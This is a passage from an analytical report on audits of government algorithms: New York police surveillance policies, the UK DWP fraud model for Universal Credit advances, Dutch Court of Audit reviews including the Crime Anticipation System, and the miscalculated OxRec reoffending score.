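The City Council amended the Act in April 2025, and the amendments became law without the mayor's signature. *Local Law No. 56 of 2025* requires separate policies for technologies with different functions. The police must now name the outside bodies that receive data and describe any unequal effects of the technology itself. They must also name each product and its manufacturer, unless this would endanger someone or interfere with an investigation. *Local Law No. 54 of 2025* gives the Department of Investigation prompt access to a full list of the NYPD's surveillance technologies, with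 updates every six months. A third bill, which a council committee passed unanimously according to citymeetings.nyc's *Committee on Public Safety* (2025), requires the police to publish a facial recognition policy and audit their use of the technology every year.

Many of these provisions closely follow recommendations from the 2022 review, which is good evidence that the inspector general influenced the law. David Siffert of the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project, a campaign group, also credited the office. In a statement published by the New York City Council, he said it had "clearly articulated" what was wrong with the NYPD's first policies.

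The amendments led the NYPD to update all its policies, which the recommendations alone had not done. It had finished by 4 February 2026, about when the new law's deadline expired. The inspector general now counts six of the 15 recommendations from 2022 as implemented and three as partly implemented. The NYPD has agreed in principle to two more, is still considering one and rejects three. Two of the rejected recommendations are requests for the rules on data access and retention in the NYPD's contracts with vendors. The refusal is odd because Local Law 54 already entitles the Department of Investigation to that information.

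The Policing Project at New York University asked the Council to require Council approval for each policy and to add ways of enforcing the Act. Neither Local Law 54 nor Local Law 56 does so. Seven years before the amendments, Seattle passed a law under which the city reviews surveillance technologies, and its police wrote 353 pages about licence plate readers alone.

### Counting results and checking documents

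Chicago's study of ShotSpotter gave the public more information about whether a technology was useful than New York's three reviews did. It reported how often officers found evidence of a gun crime after an alert and what the city was paying. New York's 2022 review has a long section on facial recognition but does not give the number of searches or how often they led police to the wrong person. A police department could pass every annual check by writing a complete policy for a gunshot detector and following it, even if the detector never helped to solve a crime.

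The New York reviews were better at revealing what technology the police had and how they used it. The inspector general learned about the fake accounts and edited photographs by questioning the people who did the work, and could have learned much less from the policies alone. Counting gun crimes would not have revealed either practice.

Chicago's approach also depended on records that New York did not have. Dispatchers in Chicago gave each alert a number and recorded what officers found, so the inspector general could count the results without the company's help. The NYPD kept the photographs it searched with and the possible matches it sent to detectives, but the portal's owner held many details of each search. Better records would make it easier to study the results of facial recognition, and the reviews of New York's policies at least identified which records were missing.

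## The UK's National Audit Office and a welfare fraud model, 2020 to 2026

Universal Credit is Britain's main benefit for working-age people who are out of work or on low pay. New claimants must wait for their first payment, so the Department for Work and Pensions offers them an advance, a loan of up to the amount they expect to receive. It paid 1.4 million advances in 2024-25, worth £0.8 billion. A machine-learning model flags requests for advances that may be fraudulent. The National Audit Office (NAO) reported on that model every year from 2022 to 2025.

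The department records how often its officials agree with the model. New York's inspector general had no record of this kind for facial recognition. For three years the department published very little of this information. The NAO made some of the facts public, but the detailed results appeared only after pressure from the Public Accounts Committee, a group of MPs who question senior officials about the NAO's findings.

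### A classifier with a control group

The model is a classifier, a program that sorts cases into categories. It learned from past requests for advances and their outcomes. According to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model*, an entry in the government's public register of algorithms, it estimates the probability that a new request is fraudulent. If the estimate is high enough, the department holds back the money while an official examines the evidence and makes a decision. Only an official can reject a request, and anyone rejected can appeal or apply again.

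The department also sends officials a control group, which includes requests that the model rated low risk. It does not show officials the risk score or tell them when the model sent a case.

If officials reject 30 of every 100 requests that the model flags, but only 10 of every 100 in a random sample, the model finds three times as much suspected fraud for the same amount of work. The first figure alone would not show that the model is useful, because officials might reject 30 of any 100 requests. Officials don't know which requests the model flagged, so they cannot be tougher on those. The low-risk requests also give an idea of how much fraud the model misses. An auditor with these counts could check the department's claims about the model without reading any code.

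The comparison works only if officials judge both groups by the same standard. For example, the department also runs a programme that reviews existing Universal Credit claims. In 2024-25 reviewers found errors in 20 per cent of the claims that the programme selected, while a separate random check found errors in 24 per cent. The lower rate does not necessarily mean that the programme did worse than random selection, because the random check counted errors as small as 10p and the programme was looking for large ones.

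For the advances model, the department reported that flagged requests were fraudulent 2.9 times as often as requests in the random sample. It did not give the two rates, which could be roughly 60 and 20 in every 100, or roughly 3 and 1. If they were 3 and 1, 97 of every 100 people the model flagged would have made an honest request.

The department's account of the sample is also unclear. The department combined low-risk and high-risk requests "in equal proportions". If this means half of each, and officials reject a share *h* of high-risk requests and *l* of low-risk ones, they reject (*h* + *l*)/2 of the sample. The model's advantage is then 2*h*/(*h* + *l*), which cannot exceed 2. To get 2.9, the department must have adjusted the sample to match the real mix of requests, or "equal proportions" must mean that it sampled the same fraction of each group. Either method would give a fair comparison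 with random selection. The NAO repeated "around three times" without explaining the calculation.

### From suspected fraud to secret results

In March 2020 the NAO reported that fraudsters were exploiting online applications for benefit advances. The Department for Work and Pensions quotes the NAO's figures in its data protection assessment, *Advances Model DWP DPIA Part 2*. By the end of 2019 the department had found 97,780 suspected cases. It multiplied that number by an average advance of £1,000 or £1,500 to estimate that between £98 million and £147 million was at risk. The department did not yet have a fraud model, but the NAO's report gave it a reason to build one.

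In 2021-22 the department tested the model on advances it was already paying, according to The Independent, and in May 2022 the model began flagging requests before payment. The department's accounts and the NAO's report on them disclosed the trial that July. The Public Law Project, a legal charity, believed this was the first confirmation that the department used machine learning to detect fraud (*DWP accounts reveal algorithm used to stop Universal Credit payments*). When an MP asked for details of the algorithm, the government said it had no plans to publish them (Parallel Parliament, *Universal Credit*).

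The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2023) disclosed that the department had tested its fraud models for unequal effects by age, gender and pregnancy before launch. The results were mostly inconclusive, partly because the department had too little data on some groups, but some models were biased towards selecting older claimants. The department considered this reasonable because people over 25 receive more money, so fraudsters tend to claim to be over 25. It told the auditors that it repeated the analysis every week and had found no other significant differences.

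The explanation is plausible for a gap between people of 24 and 26. It cannot explain a gap between people of 40 and 60, because a fraudster already pretending to be over 25 gains nothing by adding another 20 years. The NAO did not raise this problem, and it praised the department's "tight governance and control". But it reported that the department could not test properly for bias against many groups, because claimants often skipped the optional questions about themselves and some data was on a separate computer system. It recommended that the department regularly publish summaries of its findings on bias and of any effect on customer service.

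In *The Department for Work & Pensions Annual Report and Accounts 2022–23*, the Public Accounts Committee asked the department to consider how machine learning affected honest claimants and whether it affected particular groups. The department analysed the advances model in early 2024 but kept the results secret, saying that they gave no cause for concern when considered alongside its safeguards. The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2024) repeated this assurance but gave no judgement of its own. Gareth Davies, the head of the NAO, made no new recommendations that year, although the department had not published the summary of bias he had asked for in 2023.

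The committee was more persistent, and in January 2025 it was still worried about vulnerable claimants and asked the department to share the results. According to The Stack's *Don't worry about machine learning bias, DWP tells concerned MPs*, Neil Couling, a senior official, had told a hearing shortly before that the department would produce analyses it could publish, overseen by staff who did not run the model. The department briefed the committee's members privately in June and published a new analysis in July. In response to a 2022 committee report, it had first promised to tell Parliament every year how data analytics affected different groups.

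### The fairness test

The Department for Work and Pensions' *Universal Credit Advances Model* (2025) compares two rates for each group of claimants. The referral rate is the share of a group's requests that the model flags. The rejection rate is the share of those flagged requests that officials then turn down. If the model flags one group's requests much more often than others', and officials approve a much larger share of those flagged requests, the model is probably sending too many of that group's requests for review.

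The department published ratios instead of the rates. It compared each age group with people aged 35 to 44, non-UK nationals with UK nationals, and couples with single claimants. A ratio of 1 means no difference. The department called a difference "notable" if the ratio was below 0.80 or above 1.25.

The table below shows what the ratios would mean for claimants if each group made 10,000 requests, the model flagged 100 from each comparison group, and officials rejected 50 of those 100. The ratios are real, but these numbers are invented, and the last three columns depend on them.

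| Group | Referral ratio | Rejection ratio | Flagged | Rejected | Approved after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison group | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100 | 50 | 50 |
| Aged 16 to 24 | 1.67 | 1.21 | 167 | 101 | 66 |
| Aged 45 to 54 | 1.35 | 0.86 | 135 | 58 | 77 |
| Aged 55 to 65 | 2.80 | 0.58 | 280 | 81 | 199 |
| Non-UK nationals | 2.27 | 0.97 | 227 | 110 | 117 |
| Couples | 0.83 | 0.24 | 83 | 10 | 73 |

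The evidence on older claimants is strong. The model flags people aged 55 to 65 nearly three times as often as people aged 35 to 44, and officials are much less likely to agree with its flags on the older group. In the example, about four times as many of the older group go through a review and then get their money. If officials reject only a few flagged requests, the figure is closer to three times. For people aged 66 and over, the referral ratio is 49.24, but the group is tiny because people of that age can claim Universal Credit only in unusual circumstances.

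The department and the NAO also counted the result for non-UK nationals as a problem, but the case for that is weaker. Suppose fraud is twice as common among one group's requests, and the model flags them twice as often. Officials would then agree with the model equally often for both groups, which is close to what happened with non-UK nationals. The department expected the two ratios to move in the same direction, but a model that flagged people exactly in proportion to fraud would fail that test.

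The same rule was too lenient for couples. The department assessed the result as "good" because both of their ratios are below 1. But the model flagged couples almost as often as single people and was only about a quarter as likely to be right about them. By that measure, it was less accurate for couples than for people aged 55 to 65.

Equal rejection rates do not prove that the model is fair to non-UK nationals, either. The department treats every rejection as confirmed fraud. If officials were more suspicious of non-UK nationals, or if they had more trouble finding documents, the extra rejections would make the model look more accurate than it was. Honest non-UK nationals also still face a review more than twice as often as honest UK nationals.

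The public cannot tell whether the model is fair to most groups. British equality law protects nine characteristics, including race, sex and disability, but the department tested only age. It uses answers to its optional questions only when at least 70 per cent of people have answered, and too few of the people flagged by the model had. Age was available because everyone has to give a date of birth. In 2023 the department told the NAO that it was working on tests for a wider range of characteristics. Two years later it no longer had results for gender or pregnancy, which it had tried to test before launch.

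The department concluded that there were "minimal concerns" about discrimination and kept the model running, but promised to retrain it to reduce the differences by age and nationality. It also pointed out that the median delay for flagged requests that officials approved was only one day. This is somewhat reassuring, but a median doesn't show how long the longest delays were.

### Under £5 million in three years

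In October 2025 the National Audit Office's *Tackling benefit overpayments due to fraud and error* gave the first good public measure of the model's financial value. The department estimated that the model had saved £4.4 million between 2022-23 and 2024-25, but it could not separate the model's cost from its other spending on data analytics.

The auditors also interviewed representatives of three charities and a website for welfare advisers, who complained that they could not scrutinise the department's use of AI without more information. The representatives also said that honest people whom the model flags have to find and supply extra evidence, even if their money arrives only a day late. The department's figures on payment delays do not include this burden.

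The study was a limited test of the model. The auditors read unpublished papers on the model's fairness and interviewed officials, but they relied on the department's own analysis and did not rerun the model on past requests. Chicago's inspector general, by contrast, obtained the dispatch records for gunshot alerts and did his own count. The NAO warned that older and non-UK claimants faced too many reviews, but it did not mention couples. None of its six recommendations concerned fairness, and one encouraged the department to do more with data analytics.

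The NAO's repeated reviews showed how slowly the wider programme was moving. In 2023 the department had just piloted four more models, for undeclared partners, self-employment, savings and housing. In October 2025 the first three were still in development, and the NAO no longer listed the housing model. The advances model was still the only machine-learning model the department had deployed. The department had expected a £70 million investment in advanced analytics, including machine learning, to help save about £1.6 billion by 2030-31.

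On 4 December, the Public Accounts Committee (2025) questioned officials about the study. The Department for Work and Pensions later wrote to the committee that, over three years, officials had rejected around 7,000 requests flagged by the model, saving less than £5 million. This is about £700 for each rejected request and about 2,300 rejections a year, in a system that pays 1.4 million advances.

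Trendall (2026), in *What is the cost of DWP's UC anti-fraud algorithm?*, described the letter as the first public disclosure of figures on the model's impact. The NAO had already published the savings estimate in October, but the number of rejections was new. Trendall asked the department whether the savings exceeded the cost. Its spokesperson did not answer that question, and replied that the model was three times better at identifying fraud risk.

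That reply is compatible with a very small saving, because a model can be three times better than random selection and still find little if fraud is rare or the model flags few requests. The department also says the model contributed to "more than halving" fraud on advances, which is probably true but generous to the model. The department estimated fraud and error on advances at between £20 million and £85 million in 2021-22 and between £0 and £60 million in 2024-25. The model's direct savings were less than £2 million a year, so most of any fall must have come from other controls or from fraudsters who gave up.

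### Would openness help fraudsters?

The department argues that fraudsters could use details of the model to avoid being flagged. The results it eventually published give this some support. People who reported an illness were only 0.37 times as likely to be flagged as people who did not, so a fraudster who read the analysis might falsely report one. The NAO accepted in 2023 that the department had to protect its methods, but said the department should still be able to assure the public that it was treating every group fairly.

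The department weakened its case for secrecy in 2025 by publishing the kind of results it had said in 2024 were too dangerous to publish. It did not withdraw the model afterwards. The private briefing for MPs also showed that it could share sensitive results with an overseer without revealing them to fraudsters.

The department has continued to withhold a lot of information about the model. When it published its entry in the register of algorithms in December 2025, it left out 17 items, citing an exemption for information that could hinder the prevention of crime. They included the model's name and version, the data it learned from and how often the department uses it. A description of the data might help a fraudster, but the number of requests the model flags would be much less useful to one. Outsiders need that number, together with the 7,000 rejections, to work out how many people were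 reviewed and then approved.

Trendall quotes several critics. Amnesty International told the committee that the department may have created systems that are "untestable for discrimination". Caroline Selman of the Public Law Project pointed out that people can challenge a refusal of information under the Freedom of Information Act but have no right to challenge a department's omissions from the register. Sir Geoffrey Clifton-Brown, who chairs the Public Accounts Committee, said departments had to be open about machine learning to win public confidence in it.

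### The accounts report of July 2026

The National Audit Office's *Report on Accounts* (2026), dated 9 July, does not mention the model or machine learning. The auditor did not tell Parliament whether the department had kept its promise, made a year earlier, to retrain the model.

The omission makes sense given the purpose of the audit. Every year Davies must give an opinion on whether the department spent its money as Parliament intended. He and his predecessors have qualified that opinion, or recorded a serious reservation, for 38 consecutive years because of fraud and error in benefits. Machine learning first appeared in the accounts reports as one of the department's remedies. Davies has usually treated fraud and error above 1 per cent of spending as serious, which would be about £1.6 billion for benefits other than the State Pension. The model saves roughly a thousandth of that amount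 in a year.

An accounts audit is also badly suited to finding the harm that critics worry about. If the model wrongly flags a 60-year-old woman, and an official checks her documents and pays her a day later, she has still received the right amount. The accounts contain no error, however many people this happens to. The yearly audit guarantees that the NAO will return to the department and have access to papers the public cannot see, but it does not require anyone to examine a particular model.

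Davies is now reviewing the department's controls over fraud and error, using Universal Credit as the test case. He is also considering whether to raise the 1 per cent threshold. His staff are holding workshops with officials on the main causes of loss. The review could cover the advances model, but its main purpose is to judge how far the department can reduce fraud and error at a reasonable cost.

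The Department for Work and Pensions (2026) sent the Public Accounts Committee an "effectiveness assessment" of the model on 10 July, the day after Davies signed his report. The committee published the assessment on 3 September. Trendall had reported in April that it would give details of the retraining, so the department was answering to MPs about the retraining more directly than to its auditor.

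The Independent Monitoring Authority (IMA), which protects the rights of EU citizens and some other Europeans living in Britain under the Brexit agreements, also examined the model that summer. It visited the department, saw classified information and was satisfied that the model does not use nationality as a risk factor. It concluded in *DWP's fraud investigations, risk reviews and suspensions of Universal Credit* (2026), published on 6 August, that the safeguards were effective, and it took no further action.

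The IMA's check addresses only part of the concern. A model can flag non-UK nationals more often without data on nationality if it uses other facts that are more common among them. The department's own figures show that this model did flag them more often. The IMA also took assurance from an NAO accounts report, which it described as having assessed the use of machine learning in advances. The NAO's accounts reports had described the department's safeguards and repeated the department's findings on fairness, so some of the IMA's independent assurance came from the department.

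## The Netherlands Court of Audit and government algorithms, 2021 to 2026

The Netherlands Court of Audit (Algemene Rekenkamer) is the country's national audit office. It wrote one list of questions and used it to examine many algorithms, whereas Britain's NAO returned to one fraud model year after year. The nine algorithms the Court tested in 2022 included decision trees, which apply fixed rules in sequence, image recognition, and a crime forecast that learned from past data, but no large language models.

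### A list of questions

In January 2021 the Netherlands Court of Audit published *Understanding algorithms*, its first audit of government algorithms. Ministries had sent the Court dozens of algorithms, most of them fairly simple. The government had no basic requirements to judge them by, so the Court wrote an audit framework with help from experts inside and outside government. The framework drew on existing rules, including European data protection law and an international standard for information security. The Court then tried it on three algorithms.

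The framework has five headings. The table gives one question for each, taken from the Algemene Rekenkamer's *Algoritmes getoetst* (2022), which reprints the list.

| Heading | Example of a question | Risk it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Governance and accountability | Has the agency recorded its agreements with outside developers? | The developers leave and nobody else can manage the algorithm |
| Model and data | Does anyone monitor the model's output? | The model stops working in practice |
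| Privacy | Has the agency assessed the effects on data protection, if the law requires it? | The agency breaks data protection law |
| IT management | Do staff lose their access rights when they leave or change jobs? | People without permission can reach the algorithm |
| Ethics | Are the data free of unwanted bias? | The algorithm discriminates |

The Court links ethical principles, such as fairness, to questions under the other headings instead of listing separate questions under ethics. The question about bias is therefore under "model and data".

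The first three headings contain 47 questions. Some apply only to machine learning, such as whether developers kept training data separate from test data. Others apply to any formula, such as whether automated decisions comply with the law, a question the Australian Ombudsman failed to pursue in his 2017 report on Robodebt.

### Three passes out of nine

For the 2022 audit, the Court chose algorithms that had a large effect on people or businesses and that it thought agencies were most likely to be misusing. The results therefore cannot show how common such problems are across the government.

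The auditors asked each organisation to explain how it controlled every risk on the list and to provide supporting documents. They rated each control effective, partly effective or ineffective. If a control was ineffective, they treated the remaining risk as high unless the context or another safeguard reduced it. An algorithm failed the audit if even one high risk remained on an important point.

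The three algorithms that passed are all technically simple. One matches traffic fines to vehicle owners, one helps decide whether people are medically fit to drive, and one alerts municipalities to welfare payments that they may need to check. Three others, for rent benefit, state pensions and pandemic support for businesses, failed mainly on IT management. For instance, the organisations could not show that only authorised staff could change the algorithm. A search tool for immigration records, a check on passport photographs and the police's crime forecast had wider problems.

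A pass showed that an organisation had suitable controls, but not that its algorithm gave correct results. The auditors saw most of the models and could explain roughly how they worked, but they did not count errors the way Chicago's inspector general counted the results of gunshot alerts. If the paperwork was good, this kind of audit could miss a mistake in a formula, like the one a Dutch inspectorate later found in the probation service's reoffending score.

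### The passport photographs

The National Office for Identity Data uses image recognition to help judge whether photographs are good enough for identity documents. An outside supplier built and maintained the software. The contract had no clear terms on the algorithm, and the office did not know which features of a photograph the software took into account. It therefore could not check whether the software still worked properly.

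The Court of Audit called the algorithm a "black box" for the office and warned that it might reject photographs of people of some nationalities more often than others. The office had also not assessed the effects on data protection. The algorithm was opaque to the office mainly because of the contract. The Court had been able to analyse all three algorithms in its 2021 audit, and in 2022 it found that most algorithms were not black boxes to auditors.

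In the interior ministry's collected replies, *Reactie op rapport 'algoritmes getoetst'* (Ministerie van BZK, 2022), the office said it had since carried out the data protection assessment, which found no serious short-term risks. It had also set requirements for the supplier, who could no longer change the algorithm without the office's knowledge. The office added that the software checked only the position and cropping of a face, that an official could always overrule it, and that nobody had complained.

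The new rule on changes was an improvement, but knowing that a supplier has changed an algorithm doesn't show whether the new version works. The lack of complaints is also weak evidence, because someone whose photograph fails will probably have another one taken. The office could have tested for bias without seeing any code, by submitting photographs of many different people that met the standard and counting how many the software rejected from each group. Neither the Court's report nor the office's reply mentions such a test.

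### The Crime Anticipation System

The Dutch police developed the Crime Anticipation System in 2014 to forecast where and when crime was likely. The *Crime Anticipation System (CAS)* entry in the government's public Algorithm Register describes the method. The system divided each local police team's area into squares of 125 by 125 metres. For each square, it counted how many crimes of a certain type occurred in or around it over 12 weeks, and how many known suspects for that type of crime lived nearby. It then used logistic regression, a statistical method that turns such figures into a probability, to estimate the chance of another crime soon. Teams saw the riskiest squares on a map and could send extra patrols there.

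Each team could choose up to four types of crime. By November 2022, 160 teams used the system for burglary and theft from homes, and 71 used it for nuisance by young people. Until that year the model also used neighbourhood statistics, such as residents' incomes and ages.

The Court found that the police did not check the system for bias. If officers had watched some neighbourhoods more closely in the past, they would have recorded more crime there, and the model would have predicted more crime there, leading them to return. The police knew about this danger and relied mainly on crimes the public had reported. This is a sensible precaution for burglary forecasts but less convincing for drug dealing, which officers often discover themselves. The count of known suspects also depends partly on whom the police have investigated before.

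The police could have checked for bias by comparing the model's forecasts with later reports of crime. Suppose the model predicted 20 burglaries in each of two districts, and residents then reported 20 in one and 10 in the other. If forecasts repeatedly exceeded the reports in districts with many residents from ethnic minorities, the police would have had reason to suspect bias. They would also have had to consider whether extra patrols had prevented burglaries or residents had not reported them.

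The auditors also criticized the police for not carrying out a data protection assessment and for collecting data they did not need, including data on nationality, which the model did not use.

### The police reject the findings

The police wanted to keep the system running. In their reply, they argued that it forecast where crime would occur and made no decisions about individuals, so the Court had been wrong to present it as high-risk. They also objected that the Court had applied general data protection law, when a separate law covers police data.

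The legal objection has some merit but matters less than the police suggested. In a second set of answers to two MPs, *Vragen van de leden Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022), justice minister Yeşilgöz-Zegerius acknowledged that both laws require an assessment under certain conditions. She could not say whether the Court would have reached a different conclusion under the police law. The police also needed to know whether their forecasts were biased, whichever law applied.

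The Netherlands Court of Audit called the replies from the police and the migration department "worrying" and asked the responsible minister to intervene. The state secretary for digitisation, Alexandra van Huffelen, had already asked information and privacy officers to judge whether the six failed algorithms could stay in use while the organisations fixed them. Many of these officers worked for the organisations whose algorithms had failed, and all six algorithms remained in use.

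Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had defended the system in June, in her first answers to the same MPs, *Vragen van het lid Mutluer (PvdA) en Van Baarle (DENK)* (2022). She pointed out that the Court had rated 23 of the police's controls as fully effective and that many of the remaining problems concerned poor records. She also quoted the Inspectorate of Justice and Security, which had looked at the code in 2021 and found it clear. But clear code can still produce biased forecasts. She acknowledged that the inspectorate had given no opinion on the Court's concerns, and she asked the police to check both the model and the data for bias.

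### The cost of switching an algorithm off

The Netherlands Court of Audit did not ask any of the six organisations to stop using its algorithm, and it warned that switching one off also has drawbacks. Its example was a risk scan at the Social Insurance Bank. Its English summary describes the scan as an algorithm for assessing applications for personal budgets, which people use to arrange their own care, but the full Dutch report shows that it was a pilot from 2019 that alerted municipalities to possible misuse of those budgets. The results were promising, but the health minister halted the pilot because using the scan nationally required a change in the law. By early 2022 the government had not decided whether to propose one. In the meantime, officials had to do more work by hand and received fewer warnings of misuse.

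The report also discusses a model that the benefits service used from 2013 to 2020 to choose which applications staff should check. The service stopped using the model because it did not comply with data protection law, and the data protection authority found its use of nationality discriminatory. Without it, the service needed more staff to check applications.

These costs are real, though the Court did not estimate them. A fair estimate would compare the algorithm with the best lawful alternative, such as checking a random sample, rather than with doing nothing. The costs are a good reason to repair a useful algorithm quickly or plan its replacement, but a much weaker reason to keep one that breaks the law.

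### The 2024 survey and the "low risk" label

In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit published a survey of AI at 70 government organisations, its first study of AI systems specifically. The organisations reported 433 systems that they were using or had used. Of these, 167 were experiments and 141 had ended, which leaves 125. The police reported the most systems in use, with 23. About two-thirds of the systems mainly improved internal work, for example by turning speech into text.

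The organisations had weighed the benefits against the risks for fewer than half of their systems. They had put only 5 per cent, or about 22 systems, in the public Algorithm Register. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the system was meeting expectations, sometimes because nobody had set any goals.

The organisations the Court surveyed classified most of their AI systems as "minimal risk". The European Union's AI law requires organisations to assess the risk of each system, bans systems with unacceptable risks and sets extra requirements for those with high risks. The Court concluded that organisations had an incentive to classify systems as low risk, because a lower category spares them work and expense. The survey does not show how many systems were misclassified, because the Court relied on what organisations told it.

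Labelling a system low-risk can hide a problem. In 2022, for example, the police argued that the Crime Anticipation System did not need a data protection assessment because its risk was low, but an assessment would have been one way to find out whether that was true.

NL Times (2024) reported that the survey also left out systems used by the armed forces and intelligence agencies, as well as employees' casual use of programs such as ChatGPT. Like the AI inventories that US agencies compile, it could include only what organisations knew about and chose to report.

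### Why the police dropped the system

The police phased out the Crime Anticipation System from 1 December 2025. In February 2026 the newspaper NRC reported that they had done so quietly, and an MP, El Abassi, asked the justice minister, Van Weel, about it. Van Weel's answer of 30 March, *Vragen van het lid El Abassi (DENK)* (2026), did not mention the Court. He said the system had helped several teams, but its exact practical value was unclear. About 18 months earlier, the police had begun to strengthen their internal reviews of algorithms. They found that the criteria set for the system no longer met current standards, and that fixing its shortcomings would take more effort than it was worth.

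The Court can take credit for some earlier changes. The police used to receive statistics that included the percentage of "non-Western" residents in each area, which they removed before running the model. After talks with the auditors, they stopped accepting this figure at all, and both the police and the minister attributed that decision to the talks. The change was small because the model had never used the figure.

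The audit probably also led to an impact assessment. Within six months of the report, the police had started one, or a similar review, while still insisting that the law did not require it. By June 2024 the Algorithm Register listed a human rights assessment for the system. MPs were also asking about the missing assessment, but the Court's report had prompted their questions.

The case for crediting the Court with the shutdown is much weaker. It had recommended better controls, not closure, and the system ran for another three and a half years. The police also had other reasons to act, including Amnesty International's warning that the system could reinforce prejudice and the EU's adoption of its AI law in 2024. In August 2023 the police withdrew another algorithm, which predicted who would become violent, because they doubted its usefulness. They also promised a quality review of all their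 algorithms, according to NL Times (2023). The Court had not included the withdrawn algorithm among the nine it audited, which shows that the police could drop a doubtful system without a report from the Court.

The Court may have had influence even though Van Weel did not mention it. A minister has an obvious reason to credit the police's own reforms, and the Court's framework may have shaped the standards the police later applied. The internal evaluation might settle the question if it showed which standards the reviewers used and where they came from.

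Audit offices often measure their influence by how many of their recommendations agencies follow. In a letter to parliament, the Algemene Rekenkamer (2023) acknowledged that this captures only part of its impact. The measure fits this case poorly, because the Court had recommended continual checks for bias and the police removed the need for them by retiring the system. Van Weel did not give the result of the check that Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had requested in 2022. He said the police had received no indications of actual discrimination, but accepted that the forecasts might have led to closer policing of some neighbourhoods.

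### Later audits

The Court has continued to test algorithms, and by 2025 it was examining three a year as part of its annual audit of ministries, according to Ministerie van BZK's *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (2025). In the 2026 round, *Verantwoordingsonderzoek Financiën en NS* (Algemene Rekenkamer) called for improvements to an algorithm that customs officers use for export checks.

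The Algemene Rekenkamer examined the police again in its *Rapport bij het Jaarverslag 2025 Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid (VI)* (2026), which includes an audit of iTrechter, a police algorithm that works with profiles. When MPs asked about discrimination, the Algemene Rekenkamer answered in June that the police had objective grounds for the characteristics used in the profiles it examined, which reduced the risk of direct discrimination. But the police had taken no measures against indirect discrimination, which occurs when an apparently neutral characteristic puts one group at a disadvantage, and had only partly controlled the risk to privacy. Four years earlier, Yeşilgöz-Zegerius had told parliament that the police were working with the Vrije Universiteit Amsterdam on a way to detect bias across many kinds of algorithm.

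## A Dutch inspectorate finds a reoffending score miscalculated since 2018

OxRec is a simple statistical model, with weights learned from past cases, that estimates how likely a suspect or offender is to commit another crime. The three organisations of the Dutch probation service have used it since 2018 to advise prosecutors and judges, most recently about 44,000 times a year. OxRec was not among the nine algorithms that the Netherlands Court of Audit tested in 2022. In 2025 the Dutch Inspectorate of Justice and Security compared the probation service's software with the formula OxRec's developers had published, and found that the software had never calculated the score correctly.

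### From 13 answers to a risk category

A probation officer enters 13 facts about a person, which *Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid, 2026) lists in an appendix: sex, age, length of imprisonment, whether the offence was violent, any earlier violent offence, marital status, education, employment, income, a neighbourhood score, alcohol misuse, drug misuse and mental health problems. Each answer raises or lowers the person's score. In the score for violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364.

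OxRec is a Cox model, a statistical method from the 1970s for estimating how soon an event will happen. Adding *x* to the score multiplies the expected rate of reoffending by *e*^*x*. Drug misuse therefore multiplies the rate by about 1.5, and being a woman cuts it to about a quarter. The probability that someone with a score of *x* reoffends within two years is 1 − *S*^(*e*^*x*), where *S* is the share of people with a score of zero who do not reoffend in that time. If *S* is 0.8, a score of zero gives a 20 per cent risk, and a score of 0.4117 gives about 29 per cent.

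OxRec gives separate probabilities for any new crime and for a violent one, within one year and within two. It also assigns a category. For any new crime, a risk below 30 per cent is low, 30 to 50 per cent is medium, and anything higher is high. For violent crime, the boundaries are 10 and 30 per cent.

The officer gathers information on matters such as housing, work and attitude, then fills in OxRec. The software shows the result, immediately prompts the officer for their own final judgement, and copies OxRec's percentages and categories into the report. Officers may disagree with OxRec but must explain why. Judges use the reports when sentencing or considering early release, according to DutchNews.nl (2026). The inspectorate found 97 published court rulings that mentioned an OxRec estimate, all of them about reoffending in general.

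### Swedish weights for Dutch suspects

Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people who had been in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. Before the Dutch service adopted it, they tested it on data from 2011 and 2012 on 15,401 Dutch people. It greatly overestimated how many would reoffend, so they reduced everyone's estimated risk by the same factor.

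That corrected the average but kept the Swedish weights. If drug misuse matters more in the Netherlands than in Sweden, for example, reducing every estimate equally does not account for that difference. OxRec was also worse at ranking people in the Dutch test. In pairs of one person who reoffended and one who did not, it scored the reoffender higher about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 75 per cent in Sweden and 50 per cent for guessing.

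The Dutch version also omits two of the original factors, migration background and severe mental illness, such as psychosis. Migration background was left out because using it would have been ethnic discrimination. Everyone instead gets 30.75 per cent of the adjustment for migrants, which matches the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background. Severe mental illness was left out because the Dutch test data did not include it. The formula treats everyone as if they had no such illness, so the scores of people who do have one are too low. The inspectorate argued that when a factor is removed, all the weights should be recalculated without it.

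### Checking the code against the formula

The inspectorate's investigation ran from January to October 2025. It found that the probation service used seven algorithms, and it chose four for closer study: OxRec and three scoring systems for men suspected or convicted of sexual offences. Inspectors read policies, scientific studies and training material, and interviewed managers, privacy officers, software staff and five probation officers. They also obtained figures on how often officers agreed with the algorithms.

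They then read OxRec's source code, the design documents and the record of changes to the software. Because the developers had published the formula and its weights, the inspectorate could calculate the result the software should give for any set of answers. It found three faults, all present since 2018:

- The software had swapped the formula for prisoners with the one for people who were not in prison. This made prisoners' scores too low and other people's too high.
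- It treated anyone imprisoned for less than six months as if they had not been in prison. Because of the swap, these people got the prisoners' formula, which was the right one for them.
- It used the wrong weight for drug misuse when predicting reoffending in general, 0.512 instead of 0.571. In a standard Cox model, this would turn a correct risk of 31 per cent into just under 30 per cent, which moves the person from medium to low.

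The six-month fault does no harm while the formulas are swapped. But if somebody corrects only the swap, people with short prison terms start to get the wrong formula. The probation service corrected the swap in autumn 2025, according to the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's response to Parliament, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026). The ministry did not say whether the service had also corrected the six-month rule, but promised a full check of the software before OxRec returned to use.

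The inspectorate found no such faults in the algorithms for sexual offences, though their labels could mislead. One of them rates a man as high-risk if his chance of reoffending is 19.6 per cent or more, but OxRec would rate a 19.6 per cent chance of reoffending in general as low. Officers see only the label and points from the sexual-offence algorithm, not the percentage.

### What the 21 per cent figure measures

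To estimate the effect of the errors, the inspectorate listed every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million in all. For each one, it calculated the risk with both the original formula, adjusted for the Netherlands, and the probation service's version.

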